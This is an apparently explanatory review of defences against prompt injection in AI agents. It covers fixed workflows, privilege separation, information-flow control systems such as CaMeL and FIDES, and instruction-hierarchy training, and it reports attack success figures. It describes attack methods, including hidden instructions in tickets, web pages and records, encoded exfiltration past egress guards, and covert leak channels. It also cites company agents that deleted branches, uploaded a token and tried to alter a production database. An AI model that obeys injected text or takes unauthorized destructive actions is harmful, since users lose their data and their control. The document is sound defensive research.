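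The attacker can still force a wrong category. A ticket about a lost password might be classified as "refund request, urgent". If code then checks the order date and the returns policy, the attacker gains no more than they would by submitting an honest-looking refund request. But if the category triggers an immediate payment, the attacker has caused an external action by controlling fewer than five bits. The company should treat the category as a claim by the customer and make sure that each of the 24 procedures is safe for any ticket. An attacker could also mark hundreds of tickets as urgent to delay everyone else's, so the company may need to limit how many urgent tickets each customer can have.

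Dongol formalizes this comparison with an honest request, but only for leaks. The definition compares the agent with a copy that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an injection reveals nothing that the copy wouldn't also reveal in response to some input. For example, suppose a user authorizes an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing extra, because a genuine request would also obtain it. But an injection that obtains a password reset code is a leak, because no meeting request would make the copy send one.

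Fixed categories can also leak private data if the quarantined model has access to it. Dongol assumes that the attacker can make the model's answer depend on everything the model receives, including secrets. Suppose the company gives the model the account notes to help it judge urgency, and each of the 24 outcomes produces a different standard reply. The attacker could use the replies as a code. Three tickets would allow 24³ = 13,824 combinations, enough to reveal any four-digit number in the notes. The company can prevent this by giving the model only the ticket.

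### Fixed values and short notes in tests

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can still do useful work when a quarantined model may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer has checked. The developer also had to limit the length of any list of values the model returns, because an attacker might otherwise encode text as a long series of numbers.

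They built three agents. A shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for the review's relevance. It used the median of each score. A calendar agent received the other person's preferred meeting times as a choice from fixed slots. A bug-fixing agent received the type of bug, the expected size of the repair and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines, but never the bug report itself.

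| Agent | Tasks completed without the restriction | Tasks completed with it | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attacks used only one prepared text for each agent, so their failure alone is weak evidence of safety. The stronger argument is that a score from 0 to 10 cannot contain an instruction. The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance because scores and time slots contain nearly everything they need from outsiders. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of the written description in real bug reports. They accept that an attacker could still mislead an agent with false but valid values, for example by directing it to the wrong file.

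*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the quarantined model send the privileged model short notes in free text. When the quarantined model could send nothing, the agent fixed none of the bugs. With notes of up to 100 characters, each screened for injections by another model, the agent fixed 62.5%, compared with 61.2% for an agent with no protection.

No prepared attack succeeded against the agent with notes. Hu and colleagues then designed attacks for this system that made the quarantined model copy a hostile note word for word. At least one such note passed the screening in 57 of 232 runs, and the privileged model carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 of them, or 4.7% of all runs. They repeated those 11 runs five times each and the attack failed in every case, so success seems to depend partly on chance. Adding notes restored the lost usefulness but about doubled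 the running cost. It also made the protection depend on two models' judgement of a text, which a fixed workflow was supposed to avoid.

### A hospital workflow under attack

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested a divided workflow in an application that writes medical reports. A single agent originally had every tool and all the data. Kearns replaced it with four narrower ones:

- a router, which chooses the agents and tools for each type of report and sees no patient data;
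- a search agent, which retrieves the patient's record and passes on only the information that later steps need;
- an X-ray agent, which compares the patient's chest image with similar ones and has no access to personal details such as age or address;
- a writer, which produces the report.

The code rejects any tool call that is not on the agent's list. The redesign also runs an injection detector on incoming requests and builds the prompts on the server.

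Kearns used only synthetic patient records and ran 20 attack scenarios for each of three attack routes against five small commercial models. The attacker could write in a free-text field of the hospital record, plant text among the reference X-rays, or alter a request on its way from the browser to the server. The redesign had closed the third route, so it was tested in 200 trials and the original design in 300.

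Dividing the data and tools limited what an attack could reach. Attackers obtained patient records seven times from the original design and never from the redesign. Successful tool misuse fell from seven of 25 trials to none. In six of those seven cases, the model still tried to make the forbidden call and code blocked it. This supports the main claim for fixed workflows, since the protection worked after the model had failed.

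The redesign did much less to protect the diagnosis. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against it, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 result or its probability. When the hostile text was in the hospital record, attacks on the diagnosis succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 afterwards. The writer has to read the record and state a diagnosis, so the attacker needed no additional tool or data. Two scenarios that imitated a doctor's note succeeded against every model in both designs. Altering a diagnosis is similar to forcing a wrong ticket category, but worse, because a doctor may act on the report.

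Successful attacks on the diagnosis through the reference X-rays fell from 24 in 50 trials to 10. Kearns suggests that the X-ray agent's structured output may explain the difference, since the record's free text went straight to the writer. The application did not log enough to confirm this. Kearns also proposes an untested remedy in which code inserts the image analysis results into the report after the writer finishes. Injected text could then not change those values, and code could flag any sentence that contradicted them.

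The original design assembled prompts from data held in the user's browser, so a logged-in user could bypass the database's access rules by intercepting and changing a request. No choice of model could fix this weakness, and attacks that used it succeeded 59% of the time. The application also used one continuing conversation for all users, which allowed one user to retrieve another patient's report.

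Splitting the agent alone would not have fixed this. Kearns describes a hypothetical design with several narrow agents in which the browser still supplies the prompts and the router can reach outside services. An attacker could then make the router fetch patient records. The support desk would have the same flaw if, for example, the server accepted the ticket category from the customer's browser without checking it.

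Kearns compared a complete redesign with a weak original, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work. The detector accounts for at most six of the 43 attacks the redesign stopped, and the tool lists for another six. The cause is unknown for the other 31. Kearns alone scored the attacks and did not adapt any to the finished design. Kearns works for a partner of Mendix, whose platform the application used, but says the employer had no role in the study.

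### Design effort and freedom inside a step

A reader commenting on Pega's post asks how to convince business leaders, who expect agents to be quick to deploy, that defining these workflows is worth the time. The answer in the thread is that Pega's own AI design tools, Blueprint and Autopilot, shorten the work, but nobody gives figures. Jacob and colleagues, who were not selling such a tool, also found the design work hard. They set aside 52 bug reports for development and needed considerable testing before they settled on what the quarantined model should return. A company would have to repeat some of this work whenever it added a new kind of case.

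Pega argues that the effort is worthwhile because fixed limits allow agents "a wider freedom-of-agency within their defined scope". This is right for a step that lacks one of the three conditions. The model that sorts tickets can read attachments of any length and reason about them without restriction, because code accepts only 24 answers. The model that writes replies can search a customer's whole order history, because no stranger's text reaches it. But if the company defines a single step called "resolve the complaint" and gives its agent the ticket, the accounts and the mailbox, that agent has the full trifecta even though the workflow is fixed.

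Narrow steps may also improve the ordinary work. In the hospital study, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5% after the redesign, although Kearns couldn't attribute the gain to the division of tasks. Reports took longer to produce with every model, and most cost slightly more.

A fixed workflow loses more flexibility when the next step should often depend on what an outsider wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email and calendar assistant, since the user's request usually determines which actions it needs. They expect more for an agent that answers questions from a database. If no model may read the query results, the agent can't detect that the data is insufficient and try another query. A security test alone won't reveal these losses. Dongol points out that a system that blocks every action would pass, so developers also have to measure whether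 the agent still finishes its work.

On the support desk, the fixed workflow would be less useful for tickets that fit none of the eight categories or more than one. A customer might write that a sofa arrived scratched, that she'd like to keep it for a lower price, and that her address has changed. An unrestricted agent could handle all of this in one reply. The fixed workflow would choose one category and ignore the rest, or pass the ticket to an employee. To estimate how often this would happen, the company could sort a few hundred old tickets into the proposed categories before building anything and count how many don't fit exactly one.

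## Labelling data by source and checking each action

The customer with the scratched sofa asked for a lower price and a change of address in one ticket, which a fixed workflow with eight categories can't handle. An agent that chose its own steps could handle both requests, but it would have the full trifecta because it would have to read her ticket, open her account and send her a reply. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, might make such an agent acceptable. The harness labels each piece of data with its source, passes the labels on as the agent works, and checks them before each action. The agent can then meet all three conditions, because the harness blocks only the actions that combine them dangerously.

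Microsoft calls information-flow control a promising route to agents that are both secure and autonomous. Its rule of thumb for designers is to assume that an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it could do for its user. Willison starts from the same assumption and concludes that the developer should remove one of the agent's capabilities. Information-flow control lets the agent keep the capability but restricts its use based on where the data came from.

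### Two labels and two rules

An integrity label records who could have written a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. In the simplest system, integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is either public or secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list particular people.

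When an agent combines data, the output takes the most restrictive labels of its inputs. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, and *W*(*x*) is the set who could have written it, an output *y* made from *x*₁ and *x*₂ has

*R*(*y*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) and *W*(*y*) = *W*(*x*₁) ∪ *W*(*x*₂)

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, while Ben, Cara and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If each group could also edit its document, any of the four people could have influenced the summary. When a language model writes the output, the harness normally counts everything the model read as an input, because it can't identify which passages affected the output.

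Before each action, the harness checks the labels of the action's arguments against a policy for that tool and recipient. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the integrity policy, an action with consequences runs only if trusted data alone produced the call and its arguments. Under the confidentiality policy, a message goes out only if every recipient may read everything that went into it (recipients ⊆ *R*(message)).

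If developers enforce only the confidentiality policy, an attacker could still trick the agent into sending a message, but only to people entitled to its contents. Private data could still leak under the integrity policy alone, but only on the instructions of someone the system trusts. Developers can also apply the integrity policy to only some of an action's arguments. For example, they might require the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient to come from trusted sources, but let the body contain text from a web search.

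### One support reply, allowed and blocked

Suppose the support company gives its agent the policy in that example, together with the confidentiality policy. Maya logs in and writes a ticket about a late order. The harness labels the data as follows:

| Data | Who could have written it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's ticket | Maya | Maya, staff |
| Maya's email address, from her login | The company | Maya, staff |
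| Maya's order | The company | Maya, staff |
| Tom's order | The company | Tom, staff |

The agent takes the order number from the ticket, looks up the order and has a model without tools draft a reply from both. If the number is Maya's own, the draft has these readers:

{Maya, staff} ∩ {Maya, staff} = {Maya, staff}

Maya is in the set, and her address came from the trusted login. The harness therefore sends the reply, even though a stranger's text influenced its wording.

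Now suppose the ticket contains Tom's order number, or hidden instructions that lead the agent to Tom's order. The lookup succeeds, and the draft contains Tom's address. Its readers are

{Maya, staff} ∩ {Tom, staff} = {staff}

Maya is not in the set, so the harness blocks the reply. It doesn't need to detect an injection, and would also block the reply if Maya had only mistyped her order number.

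The harness would also refuse to send the reply to a different address given in the ticket, because that address came from untrusted text. This would stop a thief, but it would also stop a customer who had lost access to her old mailbox. The company would need an employee to handle such requests.

Under this policy, Maya could still manipulate what the reply says to her, for instance by making the model promise a discount. A refund tool would need a stricter policy. If the agent decided to pay a refund because of what the ticket said, the decision would depend on untrusted data, so the integrity policy would block it. The sofa customer could get one reply that addresses all her requests, but the company would still need code or an employee to approve the lower price.

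### Why the label has to follow the data

A developer might hope to avoid this tracking by searching outgoing messages for secrets. The egress guard in *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) uses code to search each call for the secret before the agent sends it. If a call contains the secret and is not going to the one trusted host, the guard refuses it. The guard also deletes the secret from the agent's answer to the user.

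The guard's decisions don't depend on how the attacker words the request, which is useful because wording strongly affected the models' behaviour. GPT-4o resisted every openly worded attack, but leaked the secret in 40% of trials when the web page presented the same leak as routine data handling.

No such leak got past the guard, but Rahman and Kim point out that this is true by definition, because the guard blocks exactly what their test counts as a leak. In a more informative test, the attacker asked the model to encode the secret. These attacks succeeded in 56.7% of trials without the guard and 50.0% with it. An improved guard that decoded the encodings they had anticipated stopped all attacks using those encodings, but let through 33.3% of attacks using others.

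An allow-list of destinations avoids this problem because it checks only where a message is going. The support desk can't rely on one because it has to write to any customer. For agents with unrestricted destinations, Rahman and Kim recommend marking the secret when it enters the system and blocking any output derived from it, even if the model has rewritten the secret. They did not test this, and they note that it requires records of where data came from, which outsiders cannot get from a closed product.

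Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) made a similar recommendation in *Silent Egress*. They placed private data in an agent's context, then asked it to summarize web pages containing hidden instructions. The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless, so a filter on the answer would have missed them.

Lan and colleagues then compared defences, with 30 runs for each. A stricter system prompt reduced the share of runs with a leak from 100% to 66.7%, while tags around the outside text had no effect. Using both reduced it to 56.7%. A domain allow-list blocked every attempt, although they had chosen an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list.

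Source tracking could help when an attacker splits a secret across several requests. In a variant of the attack where the agent divided the secret among four requests, the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. A filter may not recognize a four-character fragment as part of a password. Lan and colleagues propose labelling everything from a web page as tainted when it arrives, and passing that label to every tool call it influences. The harness could then block a suspicious call, log it or ask the user, even if the data in it looked harmless.

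They didn't build this system, and it would be difficult to do so for an agent like theirs, in which one model read the user's request, the secret and the hostile page together. Under the rule for combining labels, everything the model wrote afterwards would be labelled both secret and untrusted, so the harness would have to block legitimate requests as well. A useful system has to prevent untrusted text from influencing some of the agent's decisions. CaMeL and FIDES do this in different ways.

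### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, working with Google DeepMind, introduced CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A capability is a tag that records a value's source and who may read it. CaMeL builds on the dual-model pattern, in which a model with tools never reads text from outside sources. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system with the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and remind him about a meeting.

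1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The program passes the email to a quarantined model without tools, which must return its answer in the form of an email address.
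4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. If the user's policy lists the address as trusted, it sends the message. If not, it can ask the user to approve it.

The fixed program stops a hostile email from adding a step. Willison's original pattern would have used a false address from the quarantined model, but the tags expose it. CaMeL may also improve privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model never sees the user's emails, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own device.

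Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts and plants injections in the data. They say CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, with and without its policies. They had built a competing system, but their comparison separates the effect of the program from that of the labels.

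| Policies | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks, but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half. The benchmark has only 16 banking tasks, so these completion rates are very uncertain. The attack counts also omit runs that did not finish.

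Labels still matter, mainly when a legitimate program for the user's task already contains the tool that the attacker wants. This was the case in 47 of the 144 combinations of a task and an attack. In the other 97, the attack needed a step that such a program would not normally contain. For instance, a program that summarizes recent payments has no payment step for the attacker to hijack. The support desk's program does contain the tool the attacker wants, because every ticket leads to a reply.

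Without the policies, the fixed program can also fail. One banking task requires the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. In one run with each model, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the action. Turning the policies on prevented this.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built FIDES, the Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. Instead of writing a whole program at the start, the model keeps the usual agent loop and chooses each step after the previous one. It works like this:

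1. The model calls a tool, and the harness labels each field of the result.
2. If a field's label is more restrictive than that of the conversation, the harness stores the field under a variable name and shows the model only the name. Other fields stay visible, such as the date and amount of a payment.
3. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model extract something from it, and the harness stores the answer in a new labelled variable.
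4. The model may open a variable. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, which may rule out later actions.
5. Before each tool call, code compares the labels with the policy and refuses any call that violates it.

Suppose a user wants the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if any proposes a meeting. The agent has to learn something from the emails to decide what to do, so the quarantined model answers yes or no, and the main model sees only that answer. FIDES adds the type of a value to its label, so a developer can write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes or no but rejects untrusted free text. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the harness passes them to the calendar without showing them to the main model. An attacker could still cause a false calendar entry, but could not show instructions to the model that chooses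 the tools.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four parts of AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and the benchmark's strongest prepared attack against that model. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES without policy checks. With checks, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and concluded that none were real violations.

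AgentDojo has no source labels, so the researchers had to create them, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The zero result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right. A developer who does not know where attacks will come from might label the wrong fields as trusted.

The checks reduced the share of tasks completed, even without any attack:

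| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average across the four settings falls from 84% for the ordinary agent without checks to 50% for FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, but these figures don't support that. FIDES did better with o1, a model trained to reason at length. It completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, apparently because o1 was better at handling variables. Without policy checks, FIDES with o1 was only 6.3% behind an ordinary agent. Better models may therefore complete the tasks that FIDES failed through confusion about variables, but not those that the policy forbids.

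### Labels that spread to everything

In the ordinary agent with checks, labels spread freely. As soon as the agent reads one message from a stranger, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the harness blocks most later actions. The travel tasks were an exception because many of their tools are allowed to run on untrusted data as long as nothing private leaks.

FIDES and CaMeL slow the spread of untrusted labels by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. This does not help when the user wants the action to depend on that text, as when a banking customer asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

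Other systems have the same difficulty. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, which checks an agent's code with the type system of the programming language Haskell, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers explain that many of the tasks need flows of data "that no secure policy would admit". More precise tracking would not let the agent complete these tasks, so someone has to allow exceptions.

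Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that makes these exceptions explicit. When the privileged model writes its program, it can endorse a particular piece of untrusted data, so that the program treats it as trusted. For the bill, the program would endorse the payment details from that one file. Because the model makes this choice before it reads any outside data, an injection can't make it endorse anything.

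Randori completed between 64.6% and 75% of the banking tasks with three models, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with policies. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, Randori's rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues consider this beyond what information-flow control can prevent, and say that CaMeL's developers excluded the same case from their system's goals. Their reasoning is sound, since the user had let the file determine the payment and a source label can't show whether the file's contents are honest. But a privileged model that endorsed data too readily could disable much of the protection. Endorsement therefore makes the system's security depend partly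 on a model's judgement again, though this is safer than relying on a model that has read hostile text.

### Policies that someone must write

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users must write and maintain security policies, and warn that frequent approval requests could tire them. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen that did not just add more AI, but the policies make him "deeply nervous". He has worked on application security for two decades and still finds the permission system for Amazon's cloud services hard to understand. He hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

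The burden depends on the kind of agent. The support company has a few tools and employs developers, who could write a policy for each tool and test it on old tickets. A personal assistant connected to someone's mail, files, calendar and bank would need many more policies, and its user may know nothing about security.

Developers also have to supply the labels. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, although someone might have shared it more widely. They suggest that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector clears it. This would let the agent do more, but they warn that relying on detectors could weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fooled the detector would get a malicious document labelled as trusted.

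Some requirements can't be checked one action at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. It criticizes CaMeL's policies as local in time, because CaMeL has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, especially a rule that something must eventually happen. For example, the support company might require that customers eventually be notified of every refund. A check before the refund can't establish that the notice will follow.

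### Leaks that the labels miss

An agent can reveal a secret without copying it into a message. Suppose the support agent contacts a delivery firm only when a customer's order is worth more than £1,000. The firm can infer something about the order's value from being contacted, even if the request contains no private data. FIDES doesn't track this sort of leak. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything secret.

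CaMeL does track some of these leaks, and blocks an email if a secret determined whether to send it. Garby and colleagues found a way around this. When a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, the interpreter relabels the variable only if the change happens. Otherwise, the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value reveals the secret. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a text template made it trusted.

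CaMeL's retries can also leak data. When an attempt fails, ordinary software outside the interpreter starts another one without carrying over the labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. One bit rarely matters, but an attacker who can cause enough retries could recover the whole secret.

To exclude such errors, Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents and used a proof assistant to prove that it guarantees a form of noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their secret data, an outsider is equally likely to see any given result from either, though whether a run finishes may still reveal something. They proved a corresponding property for untrusted data. Randori also tests its program in an artificial environment with no outside data before running it on the real accounts, so its retries cannot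 leak anything. The proof assumes that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool, and endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted data.

Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and protected each with CaMeL, without adding any policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but it put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The summary still contained an instruction planted in the database, and the notification agent followed it and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

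Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the second agent's privileged model never reads the data. In their multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the loss was smaller for stronger models. The two protected versions had almost the same attack success rate, so the demonstration is better evidence that the fix is necessary. The support company would need the fix if one agent summarized tickets and passed the summaries to another as part of a request.

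### Adoption

Developers can now use information-flow control without building it themselves. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The framework labels each piece of content, passes the labels through tool calls automatically and enforces policies before a sensitive tool runs. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES is part of the framework's core package.

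The documentation lists trusted and untrusted as integrity labels, and public, private and user-identity as confidentiality labels. If the support company labelled every order only as private, the harness could not distinguish Maya's order from Tom's, and would have to either block both replies or send both.

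## Training and guarding the model so that it refuses

When source labels are too coarse to distinguish Maya's order from Tom's, a model could compare the customer's name with the name on the order, as an employee would. Some developers therefore let the agent keep its data and tools and rely on a model to refuse harmful uses of them. They either train the agent's own model to refuse or have a second model check the agent's actions.

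### The case for relying on a model

Many useful jobs, like the support desk's, need all three conditions. A coding agent, for example, reads documentation written by strangers, works on a company's private code and publishes the result. Information-flow control can protect such agents, but CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that use it, left many tasks unfinished.

A model can also take account of what the user wanted. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up the repo", and the agent decides to force-push, which would overwrite the project's shared history. The programmer probably didn't want that, but the same command would be fine if the request had been "force-push this branch". A rule in code can't interpret the request, so it has to always allow the command, always block it or always ask the programmer.

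Agents can also do damage on their own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes incidents inside the company in which its agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a production database. No attacker was involved, so keeping out untrusted content would not have helped. A model that judges the action can block it whatever the cause. Tighter permissions could also have prevented some of these incidents, since an agent without access to the production database can't alter it.

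Anthropic also argues that sandboxes need upkeep, because someone has to configure them for each new capability, and that any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. Many users give up on restrictions altogether, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An imperfect guard may therefore protect users better than a strict one if they are more likely to leave it on. The security writer Bruce Schneier accepts that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but his *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

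### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

The easiest method changes only the text that the model receives. A developer puts tags around outside text or adds a warning not to obey it, but this works only if the model complies.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested a detailed warning of this kind at OpenAI. In the warning, they ranked the system message (the developer's standing instructions) first, then the user's messages, then images and audio, and finally text from tools. They told the model to disregard any instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranked one. The warning worked much less well than training the model to respect the ranking, though it sometimes gave the trained model a little extra protection.

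Developers often build summarizing tools by writing "Summarize the following text" and pasting the text into the same message, which makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues recommend putting the task in the system message and the outside text in a separate one, so that the model has some boundary between them.

But a mark is only more text for the model to process, and tags alone did nothing to stop the leaks that Lan and colleagues measured.

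### Training a ranking of instructions

Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to apply the ranking without a reminder. They compared existing language models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, because the models can give text on a web page the same authority as the developer's instructions. In their hierarchy, the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should reply in Spanish if a customer asks it to. A customer's instruction to sell a car for $1 is "misaligned", so the model should ignore it or, if that leaves nothing to do, refuse.

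They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two main kinds of examples:

- For aligned instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.
- For misaligned instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

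To get realistic attacks for web browsing, researchers trained another model to write injections into search results and rewarded it when it confused the target model. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without the injection.

Wallace and colleagues compared this model with one that had the same general training but none of these examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% in their main tests, and by up to 34% against kinds of attack that they had deliberately left out of the training, including injections through tools other than a browser. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers warned that it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and expected agents to need other safeguards.

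OpenAI then used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. Willison reports in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found the hierarchy had little effect on common injections. Rehberger concluded that system instructions are "still not a security boundary".

The 2024 training also treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned, which Wallace and colleagues listed as something to refine. The support desk's agent, for example, receives tickets through a tool, and a ticket may contain an instruction such as "please change my delivery address." Ignoring all such instructions would protect the agent from hostile tickets but also prevent it from doing what customers ask.

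### Later versions of the hierarchy

OpenAI's main successor defines the ranking more exactly. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four levels, in the order system, developer, user and tool. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and *C*ᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*. Going down the levels,

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set is not empty, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

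The model therefore follows a lower-priority instruction only if it can do so without violating any higher-priority one. Suppose the support company's developer tells the agent to discuss only the logged-in customer's orders. If Maya's ticket asks for a reply in Spanish, the agent can satisfy both instructions, so it should write in Spanish. If the ticket asks for Tom's address, the agent can't satisfy both, so it should ignore the request.

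Suppose the developer wrote only "answer questions about orders". A reply with Tom's address satisfies both that instruction and the ticket's, so a model that applied the formula perfectly could still send it. The ranking resolves conflicts between instructions, so it can prevent the theft only if the developer has foreseen it and forbidden it.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a blank where an attacking model writes a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with it. The attacking model tests each attempt on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it, up to a fixed number of tries, so the attacks get harder as training goes on.

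A short Python program then grades the answer. Guo and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because the model being trained can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. They kept the tasks easy so that a failure would usually mean the model had obeyed the wrong source. They also included harmless requests that the attacker had reworded to look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

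| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The trained model also got the maximum score on an internal OpenAI test of injections against agents. But that test used a fixed set of attacks, and the people who could adapt their attacks still succeeded 11.8% of the time. The model's scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but its chat answers became slightly less popular.

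Other researchers have changed the ranking or the training examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalizes more serious violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each instruction to produce the right and wrong answers. Its training set contains only conflicts between the system message and the user, so it doesn't directly teach the model about hostile web pages or tickets.

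### Training on separate channels

StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates instructions from data more strictly. Ordinary software puts the developer's instruction and the outside text in separate parts of the prompt, with reserved markers between them. It removes any copies of the markers from the outside text so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers then trained a model on ordinary instruction-following examples, some of which had an extra instruction planted in the data that the correct answer always ignored. They reported much better resistance to injection with little or no loss of usefulness.

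Wallace and colleagues point out that StruQ trains a model to ignore every instruction in the data, while their own method, the hierarchy, lets it follow the compatible ones. StruQ's rule has no drawback for a summarizing tool, which should never obey the text it summarizes. For the support desk, it has the same drawback as OpenAI's 2024 rule for tool results.

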